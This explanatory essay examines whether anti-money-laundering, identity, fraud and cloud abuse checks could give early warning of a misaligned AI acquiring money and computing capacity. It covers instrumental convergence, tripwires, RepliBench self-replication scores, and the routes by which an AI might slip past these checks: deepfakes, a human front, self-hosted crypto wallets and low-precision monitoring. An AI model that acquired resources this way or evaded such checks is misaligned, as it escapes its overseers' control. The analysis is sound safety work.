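# Money-laundering, identity and fraud checks as early warnings of an AI acquiring resources

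## What the checks are for, and the question put to them

Banks, payment companies and cloud providers check who their customers are and watch what those customers do. A bank asks for proof of identity before it opens an account and screens payments afterwards. A card company scores purchases for fraud risk. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, looks for stolen payment cards and abuse of its machines. The law requires some of these checks, and firms run others to limit losses. All of them developed in response to human offenders. A newer question is whether they would also give early warning of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that had begun to gather money and computers nobody meant it to have.

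A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Resource acquisition* means obtaining money, accounts or computing capacity beyond what the system's operators gave it. This includes opening a second cloud account for the system's own purposes, but not spending its operator's budget, however large, on its operator's task. The question is most pressing for *AI agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a payment method or a cloud account, because an agent may be able to sign up and pay from the start.

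### Why an AI might seek money and computing capacity

The argument that almost any goal would lead a capable AI to seek resources is older than today's systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. The argument does not assume malice or an unusual goal. His example, from a 2008 lecture published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to obtain more energy and matter, because they would help it serve its goal better, and since that goal concerns only chess, the robot gives no weight to the people who lose out.

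The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same thought more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He repeated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Computing capacity is a clear example, because a system with more of it can run faster and for longer. A modest goal does not obviously limit how many resources an agent would use. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to verify that it had made 32, as long as the extra checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes more computing power as "a nearly universal means to almost anything".

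Omohundro's basic resources were space, time, free energy and matter. Money is relevant because it buys computers and electricity in the present economy. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary that an online reading group used to discuss Bostrom's book, lists two ways a very capable AI might get money, which are stealing it (and hardware) by hacking and earning it through economic productivity. Banks have a legal duty to look for the proceeds of crime, which include stolen money but not payment for useful work, even if no human authorised the worker.

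Bostrom limited his thesis by noting that an agent may not find acquiring resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so, or if it competes with others of similar power. Both conditions arguably fit existing AI systems better than the superintelligence he had in mind, and other philosophers dispute how generally agents would seek resources. He also warned that convergence does not make behaviour easy to predict. His thesis supports the expectation that an agent would seek resources by some route, but a bank's screening software has to look for something specific.

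### What each check is for

*Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules* are laws that require financial firms to look for and report money that may come from crime. Launderers move illegally obtained money through legitimate channels to hide its source (*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System*, a 2023 Cambridge University Press chapter). Because much of that money passes through banks, governments have made banks gatekeepers. The rules are meant to uncover the crime behind the money, using what banks report to the authorities. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards, which more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow.

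*Know-your-customer (KYC) checks* are the steps a firm takes to establish who a customer is, before and while serving them. The firm identifies the customer and verifies the identity against other sources. If the customer is a company, the firm also looks for the *beneficial owner*, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company or account. The checks exist so that investigators can find a person to hold accountable if something goes wrong. They are based on the assumption that every chain of ownership ends with a person.

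*Transaction monitoring* is the automated screening of payments for patterns that suggest crime. In the traditional design, people write fixed criteria, the software raises an alert when activity meets them, and a compliance officer investigates. If the activity still looks suspicious, the firm files a *suspicious activity report (SAR)*, a confidential report to the authorities. According to the Cambridge chapter, monitoring picks out unusual patterns of transactions rather than criminal behaviour as such. An AI's payments could therefore set off an alert even if nobody had written a rule about AI, but the alert would look like any other to the compliance officer.

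Fraud scoring has a narrower purpose, which is to protect the cardholder, the merchant and the card issuer from loss. When someone pays by card, software estimates within moments how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and the firm approves it, declines it or asks for further proof. The scoring is meant to check whether the rightful holder is paying, and has little to do with whether the money came from a lawful source.

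Cloud abuse monitoring protects the provider from customers who will not pay, and everyone else from misuse of the provider's machines, such as attacks on other computers or cryptocurrency mining at someone else's expense. Staff and software check sign-ups, payment methods and how customers use the machines. This may be the check closest to what an AI seeking computing capacity needs, although the people who designed the monitoring had thieves and spammers in mind.

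All five arrangements can end in a *flag*, which means a person or an automated system has marked an account, payment or workload as suspicious. A flag's usefulness depends on who sees it and what that person can do about it.

### Tripwires and barriers

In writing on AI safety, a tripwire is usually a test on the AI itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down at signs of dangerous activity. The programmers can then study the recordings and change the code before restarting it. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 13* (2014), says the tests can cover behaviour, ability or content. For behaviour, Bostrom imagines a fake internet port that triggers a shutdown if a system that should not want internet access tries to use it. For ability, the developers test frequently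 for sudden gains in skill. For content, they inspect the system's internal processes. Bostrom includes the system's use of resources here, which the developers might monitor for unexpected patterns.

He warned that a superintelligent system might find a way round any tripwire humans could devise, so he valued the method mainly as an additional safeguard during development. He also insisted that a tripwire's benefit depends entirely on how people respond when it is triggered. If impatient managers simply switch the system back on, even a tripwire that worked as intended has added no safety.

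Later writers have used "tripwire" in related ways. Goldstein and Robinson build the tripwire into the AI's goal, proposing an AI that seeks only to be shut down and whose off-button is locked in a safe it can open only by cracking codes. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off before it harmed anyone. Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the word for a level of AI capability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards.

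*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a working system close to Bostrom's sense. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitoring alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. After its models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI itself judged that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The people who receive the alert know that an AI is running, know which one it is and can stop it.

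Calling a bank's checks a tripwire for AI stretches the term in three ways. The bank tests a customer or a payment, and its staff do not know that an AI is behind either. They can freeze an account, but they cannot shut down a system that runs on somebody else's computers. The developer or cloud provider could shut it down, but they do not see the bank's alerts. The checks can still serve as an alarm, so *tripwire* will mean a check whose value lies in alerting someone who can act.

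A *barrier* is a check that is valuable because it stops or slows an action, whether or not anyone learns of it. Suppose an AI agent tries to rent a server with a card it has no right to use, and the card issuer's software declines the payment. The check has worked as a barrier because the purchase failed. But card issuers also routinely decline payments because of typing errors and empty accounts, so quite possibly no human ever looks at this one and the check warns nobody.

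A check can also serve as an alarm without being a barrier. A bank may let a payment through, find it odd the next morning and file a report on it. The money has gone, but an investigator now has a name and an account number to start from. Bostrom's mechanism did both, since the same event that shut the system down also alerted the programmers to examine it. In commerce, a check often does only one, and a firm that wants to limit its losses has good reason to pay for barriers and much less reason to pay for alarms that only benefit others.

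### How a check can be wrong

A check can fail in two directions. A *false negative* is illicit activity that the check does not flag. A *false positive* is innocent activity that it does flag. The *miss rate* is the share of all illicit activity that goes unflagged, or false negatives divided by the total of illicit cases:

miss rate = illicit cases not flagged ÷ all illicit cases

Suppose a bank handles a million payments in a month, 1,000 of them illicit, and its software flags 10,000 payments, 400 of them illicit.

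| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments | 400 | 600 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Innocent payments | 9,600 (false positives) | 989,400 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60 percent. Of the flags, 96 percent are false, so a compliance officer who reviews them will nearly always be looking at an innocent customer. Yet the software flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the innocent payments. These three rates describe the same month at the same bank, and people regularly confuse them. For example, the Cambridge chapter gives a false positive rate "above 98 per cent" for rule-based systems. This is the share of alerts that turn out to be false, and it does not measure how much crime the systems miss.

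Reducing one error increases the other. If the bank loosens its criteria to flag more payments, it misses less crime but its staff have more false alarms to review. Tightening the criteria does the reverse. The miss rate is also harder to measure. The bank can count the payments it flags, but in practice nobody has a list of the ones it missed, and the figure of 600 in the example is known only because the example is invented.

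### The two claims

Two competing claims about these checks could both be true. One is that acquiring resources is the most visible stage of a misaligned AI's plan, and the other is that the checks would still have trouble detecting it. The claims are compatible because the first compares that stage with the others, while the second concerns how well the checks work in absolute terms.

According to the more hopeful claim, acquiring resources brings such a plan into contact with the most closely watched systems in the economy. Before that point, much of what an AI does happens on its developer's computers, where only the developer can look. To get money or rent machines, it must deal with outside firms, many of which have to ask who their customers are, keep records and report anything they find suspicious. The firms already do this for reasons unrelated to AI, and they can do it without a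 theory of misalignment or access to the model. An AI that needs computing capacity for months must also keep paying for it, which gives the firms repeated chances to notice something.

Sceptics argue that these checks already miss most crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found that authorities were seizing and freezing "much less than one per cent" of illicit financial flows worldwide, according to UN News in *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009*, though the figure is old and counts money seized rather than money detected. Large banks with large compliance departments still incur fines for failures in their controls. If human criminals routinely get through, sceptics see no reason why a capable AI would fare worse. Even when a check flags an account opened by an AI, the firm will probably close it as ordinary fraud, and nobody will learn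 that an AI was involved.

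## Identity checks: whether an AI can become a customer

An AI system cannot legally be a bank's customer, because a customer must be a person and the law does not count AI systems as persons. A misaligned AI that wanted an account would need to use somebody else's name or an invented one. Banks have long dealt with people who give false names, and their identity checks are mainly designed to catch them. The checks do much less to establish who will make decisions about the account when the name is genuine.

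### Who counts as a customer

A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and sign contracts in its own name. The US anti-money-laundering regulations in the eCFR define "person" with a list that starts with individuals and corporations and ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". US law does not currently give AI systems legal personality, but if a legislature did, they would presumably fit that last phrase without any amendment to the regulations.

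An individual can also open an account for something that is not a legal person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives a civic club as an example. The individual then counts as the customer, and the bank records their details. If someone tried to open an account for an AI this way, the bank would probably record that person as the customer.

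### How a bank opens an account

US banks must follow a written customer identification programme, and eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets the minimum requirements. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreign customers can give the number of a passport or similar government document.

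The bank then verifies these details against documents, other sources or both. For an individual, the usual document is an unexpired government identity card or passport with a photograph. A company might supply its articles of incorporation or a business licence. The bank can also contact the customer, compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database, or ask other banks for references. It has to verify enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to confirm every detail. FFIEC encourages banks to look at more than one document because counterfeits are available.

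The US rule allows a bank to finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after the account opens, but the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 normally require the bank to do so before the business relationship begins. If a UK bank opens the account earlier, it must not allow transactions until it has finished verification.

Many customers never visit a branch. In Hong Kong, customers opened 74 percent of new accounts remotely in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by the territory's banking regulator, the HKMA. The US rule requires banks to have procedures for such customers but does not prescribe a technique. A common technique is the liveness test, in which the applicant looks into a phone camera and perhaps turns their head. Software then judges whether the face is live and whether it matches the photograph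 on the identity document. Only this step checks for a living person, since the others compare records with other records. Because it covers a single moment, it cannot show who will operate the account later.

A bank could ask whether an AI is filling in the form, but the US identification rule does not require banks to ask, and a misaligned AI might not answer truthfully. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, introduced RealityTest, a benchmark that it says measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

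Banks also compare names with sanctions lists of people and organisations they may not deal with. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes the main lists, and FFIEC treats this screening as a separate duty from identification. The identification rule also provides for comparison with a government list of suspected terrorists, but the government had not designated one when FFIEC published its manual. Screening can only find names already on a list, so an AI using a borrowed name would produce a match only if the name's real owner was listed.

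If the bank cannot verify a customer, its procedures must specify when it will refuse or close the account and when it will file a suspicious activity report. A refusal blocks the applicant, but it gives early warning only if the bank files a report, and the bank may have little to report beyond a document that did not match. A successful application leaves more records. The bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must also keep a description of the documents it relied on, and of how it resolved any serious discrepancy, for five years after making the record. An investigator who becomes suspicious months later can consult these records.

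The bank's duties continue after the account opens. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports. Its guidance, *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), requires banks to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, monitor it and update customer information according to risk. If a customer says an account is for household bills but then uses it to buy large amounts of computing capacity, the bank would have a reason to ask questions, though most possible explanations would have nothing to do with a misaligned AI.

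### The people behind a company

A company can open a bank account in its own name, but it must give the bank the name of at least one person. US rules define its beneficial owners as every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of it, plus one individual who controls it, meaning someone with significant responsibility for managing it, such as its chief executive. No more than four people can each own 25 percent, so a company has between one and five beneficial owners. If nobody owns that much, the company must still name the person in control.

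FinCEN illustrates indirect ownership with a customer that belongs to two other companies, A and B, each of which holds half of it.

| Individual | Share through Company A | Share through Company B | Total | Beneficial owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 30% | none | 30% | Yes |
| Betty | 20% | 16⅔% | 36⅔% | Yes |
| Carl | none | 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |
| Diane | none | 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |

Betty holds less than 25 percent through either company, but the bank adds her shares together. An AI cannot appear in the table, and a company cannot name one as the person in control.

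The bank mostly depends on the company for these facts. FinCEN does not accept "nominees" or "straw men", meaning people who lend their names to the real owner, but it makes the company responsible for naming the right people. The bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure independently, and it may rely on what the company's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. It still has to verify the identity of the people named. That check can establish that Allan exists and that his details are correct, but not that he owns 30 percent of the company.

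In February 2026 FinCEN also relaxed the rule on when banks must identify and verify a company's owners. Banks previously had to do so every time the company opened an account. They now have to do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when they learn something that casts doubt on earlier information, or when their own risk procedures require it. The change saves banks from repeating work, but it also removes some routine occasions when a bank might have discovered that control of a company had changed.

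### The US company register

An official register of owners would make it easier for a bank or an investigator to check a company's answers. The United States set out to build one under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress adopted in 2021 and FinCEN implemented in 2024. The Act required most companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN.

In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. That left only about 20,000 foreign companies under the rule, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. In U.S. Treasury's press release, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial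 Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reports a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said that ending them would not compromise national security. Foreign companies must still report their foreign owners.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the exemption on 27 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. They argue that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting more than 99.9 percent of the companies that would otherwise report, and they want the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to complete by February 2027. Three weeks before the suit, the Supreme Court declined to review an appeals court's decision upholding the Act itself. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), a law firm's commentary,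 treats the two developments as signs that the reporting requirement may return.

A US bank must still ask the same questions of a company opening its first account, but it is now harder to check the answers, or to find out who owns a company before a bank becomes suspicious of it. In Britain, by contrast, the company registry, Companies House, publishes the names of people with significant control, which usually means more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. British banks may not rely on that register alone, and they must report material discrepancies between it and what they learn from the customer. In November 2025 Companies House also began to require directors and significant owners to verify their identity, with a transition period for existing ones. An AI that wanted to use a company would therefore need a verified human earlier in Britain than in much of the United States.

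### Whether a model could pass the checks

AISI has tested AI models on simplified versions of these tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes results from RepliBench, 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers without help. The tasks include passing the KYC checks that financial services require and buying computing capacity from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 percent.

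The 60 percent is an average over tasks that also include obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there, so it is not the rate at which models pass identity checks. When Sid Black and colleagues at AISI introduced RepliBench in April 2025, they reported that models could already rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass KYC checks. The later report does not include a separate score for KYC.

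It does show that the strongest models were better at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing capacity than at the later steps of replicating onto the new machines and keeping access to them. This is mildly encouraging for using the checks as an early warning. If the same were true outside the laboratory, a model would be able to try to acquire resources before it could do much with them, and some early attempts would probably be clumsy enough to attract attention.

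AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The evaluations simplify the actions they represent, and a real attempt would require several of them in sequence without anyone detecting it. A rough calculation shows why the sequence matters. A model with a 60 percent chance of success at each of five independent steps, and one try at each, would complete all five about 8 percent of the time:

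0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

In practice, the steps are not independent, and a model might be able to retry a failed one. But a failed identity check can leave a rejected document or a closed account in a bank's records, so retrying carries a risk that is absent in a test. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. The scores measure what models can do when researchers assign the task, not how often they would choose to do it.

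The results are also getting old, since they cover models released only up to October 2025, and AISI acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. The posts listed on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 include work on whether agents can break out of the restricted environments researchers run them in, but no newer self-replication scores. Current models would probably do better than 60 percent on the same tasks, but it is unknown how much better they would do against a real bank.

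### How the checks hold up against people

Evidence about human applicants is more informative in some ways because it comes from real firms. In the best-known experiment, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in over 180 countries. International standards call on such firms to establish who their customers are. The researchers varied the customer's profile at random, so that some enquiries appeared to come from an unremarkable businessman while others contained hints of corruption or terrorist financing.

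In 48 percent of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in reputed tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply.

These percentages are shares of replies. Many firms never answered, and some may have stayed silent to politely turn away a suspicious customer, so the results do not mean that half of all firms would have formed an anonymous company. The researchers also stopped before forming any companies, and a firm might have asked for documents later. The data are well over a decade old, and some countries have tightened their rules since. Most importantly, a bank applies its own checks when a company applies for an account.

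The experiment is still relevant to AI because the researchers conducted it by email, and current models can write such emails. Where a firm asked for no documents, its staff had no way of knowing whether a human had written to them, and no stated reason to care. The weakness was that these firms did not apply the check, so better detection software would not have helped them.

For firms that do ask, the newer concern is deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or voice recordings made with AI. In November 2024 FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. It had seen an increase in suspicious activity reports about them from 2023 onwards, many of which described altered or AI-generated identity documents. According to FinCEN, institutions often discovered the fakes when they looked again at the documents a customer had used to open an account. The initial checks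 hadn't stopped these accounts from being opened, but keeping the documents let the banks detect the fakes later.

FinCEN also asked institutions to put a standard phrase in any report involving suspected deepfakes, so its analysts could find these reports. The phrase identifies reports about people using AI as a tool, but a report about an AI acting for itself could carry the same phrase. An analyst would have no obvious reason to distinguish the two.

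Official figures show that identity fraud is common, but not how often it succeeds. A FinCEN analysis published in January 2024 found that about 1.6 million of the reports it received in 2021, or 42 percent, related to identity and involved $212 billion in suspicious activity. The reports cover only cases that institutions noticed. In June 2026 the HKMA warned that synthetic identities made with AI could challenge existing verification methods, but it did not estimate how many accounts they had opened. Neither regulator's figures show how often deepfakes get past identity checks.

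### A human who fronts for the AI

An AI has less need for deepfakes if a real person is willing to open the account for it. That person could present a genuine passport, pass the liveness test and appear on no sanctions list. Every check would return a correct result, but the bank would still not know that an AI was making the decisions.

Banks already face this problem with human criminals. Besides nominees, criminals use money mules, who let other people move money through their accounts, sometimes knowingly and sometimes because they were deceived. Someone fronting for an AI could likewise be an accomplice, or could believe they worked for an ordinary company whose managers they had never met. The account might look the same to the bank in either case.

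FinCEN's ban on nominees is aimed at hidden human owners, and it fits an AI awkwardly. Suppose an AI makes all of a company's decisions and a human director only signs what it produces. The company must name an individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it. Naming the director may be formally correct, because he holds the office and carries the legal responsibility. The bank would then have followed its rules without learning anything about the AI.

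Plenty of legitimate businesses could come to look similar from the bank's side, with a human owner who leaves routine payments to software. The difference is whether the human has authorised what the AI does and can stop it. An identity check does not measure that. (An AI agent that uses its own user's login does not go through account opening at all.)

Even so, needing a human makes this harder for the AI. It has to find someone, persuade or pay them, and keep their cooperation for as long as it needs the account. That person can refuse, take the money or go to the police. If the bank freezes the account, investigators can question them. An accomplice might tell investigators about the AI. Someone the AI had deceived could at least describe how the instructions arrived, though they might sincerely believe the instructions came from a human employer. Either way, the identity check would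 have given investigators a witness they would not have if the AI could open accounts alone.

Banks also look for fronts directly. Two of the four banks in HKMA's case studies screen for money mules when customers open accounts, one checking individuals and the other companies. This screening could flag an AI's front without being redesigned, though the bank would probably treat it as an ordinary mule account.

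### A wallet that needs no customer

People can hold cryptocurrency without passing an identity check. Most cryptocurrencies keep their records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. To control funds on it, the holder needs a private key, a secret number stored in software called a wallet. Some people leave their keys with a company and become its customers. Others keep the keys themselves in a self-hosted wallet, which requires no account with a company. Software can generate a key, so an AI could hold funds this way without giving anyone a name.

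AI systems already have tools for moving such funds. AISI examined more than 1,000 finance-related interfaces that let AI systems use outside services, published between December 2024 and July 2025, and classified them by how much they let an AI do. A growing share of new interfaces let an AI carry out transactions, including cryptocurrency transfers, with the sharpest increase between June and July 2025. AISI worked from public listings and did not test whether the interfaces worked as their publishers claimed. The tools also serve ordinary users who want an agent to trade or make payments on their behalf, so their growth shows wider access but is weak evidence of misuse.

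Identity checks apply again when the funds reach a company that has to know its customers, usually an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The US definition of a money transmitter in the eCFR does not mention cryptocurrency, but it covers anyone who accepts "value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmits it to another person or place. In 2019 guidance, FinCEN confirmed that this includes businesses that exchange or transmit cryptocurrency for others, but not someone who uses a self-hosted wallet to buy things for themselves. Money transmitters must have anti-money-laundering programmes. Since December 2024, the European Union has also required cryptocurrency firms to verify that a customer controls their own self-hosted wallet when the customer moves more than €1,000 to or from it.

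A self-hosted wallet requires no account, but on Bitcoin's blockchain and many others, anyone can see its transfers. These records don't include the names of the people who control the wallets. If funds later arrive at an exchange, investigators can trace them back through the blockchain and ask the exchange for its customer's details, but that customer may be a person fronting for an AI. Nothing on the blockchain distinguishes an AI's wallet from a person's.

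Some sellers accept cryptocurrency directly, so the buyer doesn't need an exchange. Any identity check then depends on what the seller requires at sign-up. An AI buying computing capacity would buy it from a cloud provider, which is not subject to the customer identification rules for banks.

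## How banks and payment processors flag unusual payments

A bank's software compares customers' payments with expected patterns and flags departures, called *anomalies*. The expected pattern can come from the customer's own past payments, from similar customers or from a rule written by bank staff, so a payment can be an anomaly by one standard but not by another.

Unusual payments can be legitimate. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, another part of the US examiners' manual, gives the examples of a house sale, a gift and an inheritance, any of which can bring far more money into an account than usual. Illegal activity can also look normal for an account. A cheque-cashing business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. If one has deposited large amounts of cash ever since it opened, a bank would notice anything unusual only by comparing it with other cheque-cashing businesses.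 A bank could likewise flag a misaligned AI's unusual but legal payments, or miss illegal ones that look normal.

### One payment through a bank

Suppose a small design company usually receives payments of about $3,000 from local clients. Then it receives $40,000 from a foreign company that has never paid it before, and sends most of the money to a cloud provider the same afternoon. It is much more likely that the owner has won a big contract and needs computers to produce the images than that an AI is running the company.

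The bank's software may first apply rules with fixed thresholds. The simplest systems check a single criterion, such as the size of a payment. More advanced ones combine several criteria and can apply stricter rules to customers the bank considers risky. For example, a rule might flag large payments from new foreign payers when the money leaves the account within a day. Compliance staff can easily explain such a rule to an examiner, but somebody has to think of the pattern before the software can find it.

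Statistical scoring measures how far a payment departs from the customer's profile. A simple method is to count standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a measure of how much the company's payments typically vary. If that figure is $1,000, the new payment is 37 standard deviations above the average:

(40,000 − 3,000) ÷ 1,000 = 37

A $40,000 payment can be extremely unusual for a small design firm, but larger design firms may receive one every week. Many systems therefore compare customers with a peer group as well as with their own past payments. They can combine several measures, including the timing of payments and the countries involved, into a single score.

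Network analysis examines the links between accounts. If the same foreign company had paid 20 other new businesses, and all of them had bought computing capacity, the group would look more unusual than any one of the businesses. Accounts can also be linked by evidence other than payments. A digital bank in HKMA's case studies found signs of organised activity across more than 200 accounts because customers' photographs showed similar rooms, vehicles or sets of phones. Network analysis could be useful against an AI that operated many accounts, but a bank normally sees only its own side of a payment to another bank.

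When a payment meets a rule or scores above a threshold, the software raises an alert. Alerts can also come from employees or police enquiries. Some banks now rank alerts before anyone reads them. For example, a regional bank in HKMA's report kept its older monitoring system, added a machine-learning model to prioritise its alerts, and then added a second model to give each customer a risk score between 0 and 1.

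An analyst then compares the payment with what the bank knows about the company and may ask the owner to explain it. A contract and an invoice might be enough. If the payment remains unexplained, the analyst passes the case to the person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report.

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* sets out the US rule. A bank must report a completed or attempted transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

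- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise money that does.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The last of these is the most relevant to the design company, because the bank does not have to say what crime it suspects. Law enforcement investigates the crime. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment," so two careful banks could treat the same payment differently. It asks examiners to assess the bank's process rather than second-guess individual decisions.

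The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to FFIEC, this period begins when a review concludes that the payment is suspicious, not when the software flags it. If an analyst opened the alert two weeks after the design company's payment and took another week to reach that conclusion, the bank could file 51 days after the payment and still meet the deadline. In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

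A suspicious activity report can be a slow warning. A report that comes after 51 days might still be useful against an AI that needed computing capacity for a year, but it would come too late for one that needed it only for a weekend. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, so the report should not alert whoever controls the account.

### Fraud scoring

If the design company pays the cloud provider by card, the payment also goes through fraud scoring. Both the card's issuer and the payment processor, the firm that handles card payments for the cloud provider, can score it. They have to decide while the customer waits, so there is usually no time for an analyst to review the payment. The software relies on details such as the amount, the device and the card's recent use.

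How much risk a firm accepts depends largely on its own losses. Suppose an online shop loses $100 if a sale turns out to be fraudulent and earns $10 if it is genuine. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the shop does better by declining the payment when:

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 10

The shop's expected loss exceeds its expected profit when *p*, the chance of fraud, is above about 9 percent. It would therefore accept a payment with a 5 percent chance of fraud, and would accept even more risk if its profit margin were higher. The calculation does not include harm to anyone else, so a shop has no commercial reason to decline a payment just because an AI might use the purchase for something its operators didn't intend.

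Fraud scoring has a big advantage over transaction monitoring because fraud victims complain. Cardholders dispute charges they don't recognise, and firms use the disputes to label past payments as fraudulent and train their software. Money laundering often produces no complaint, because the customer who could complain is taking part. The fraud labels are still imperfect, since a dispute may arrive weeks after the payment and some people dispute purchases they made. A declined payment produces no dispute, so the firm may never learn whether it was right to decline it.

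Stripe, a large payment processor, said in May 2025 that a new AI model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59 to 97 percent. In these attacks, criminals try out stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. The figures are Stripe's own and cover only this type of attack. They do not include how often the model flagged innocent customers.

If a misaligned AI used stolen cards, fraud scoring could block some of its payments, and disputes could later expose others. Both depend on the cardholder not having agreed to pay, so scoring would be much less useful if the AI used a card in the name of someone willing to help it.

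### Why most flags can be false

Transaction monitoring and fraud scoring both look for rare events, and this makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are illicit. Its software catches half of the illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- true flags: 50% × 100 = 50
- false flags: 1% × 999,900 ≈ 10,000
- precision: 50 ÷ 10,050 ≈ 0.5%

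If software screened one million accounts, 100 of them illicit, and flagged half of the illicit accounts and 1 percent of the innocent ones, analysts would have to review about 200 accounts for every illicit one they found. This is mainly because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are illicit, is so low. If 10,000 of the accounts were illicit, the same software would produce 5,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 34 percent.

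The bank can improve precision by raising the threshold so that the software flags only the payments with the highest scores. The table continues the example with invented figures.

| Threshold | Illicit accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Tighter | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 80% |
| Tightest | 5 | 100 | 5% | 95% |

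At the tightest threshold, the analysts review only 105 accounts, but the software misses 95 of the 100 illicit ones, and 100 of the 105 flags are still false. To catch 50 illicit accounts with 50 percent precision, the software could wrongly flag only 50 innocent customers, or one in 20,000.

A bank with few analysts may reasonably prefer a threshold that produces fewer alerts. Someone who wanted early warning of a misaligned AI might accept many more false alarms, since missing the one case could be very harmful, but the bank sets the threshold and pays the analysts. Accounts controlled by a misaligned AI would presumably also be much rarer than accounts controlled by criminals. If the example included one such account and the software flagged it at the original threshold, it would be one alert among roughly 10,000, and even the correct alerts would nearly all concern human criminals.

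Banks report that newer software does better. A global bank in the HKMA's case studies, which monitors over a billion transactions a month, said machine learning had cut its false positives by 60 percent and increased its detection of suspicious activity two to four times. This would be a major improvement, but most flags would still be false because illicit accounts are so rare. If the bank in the example had 60 percent fewer false flags and caught all 100 illicit accounts, its precision would still be only 2.4 percent.

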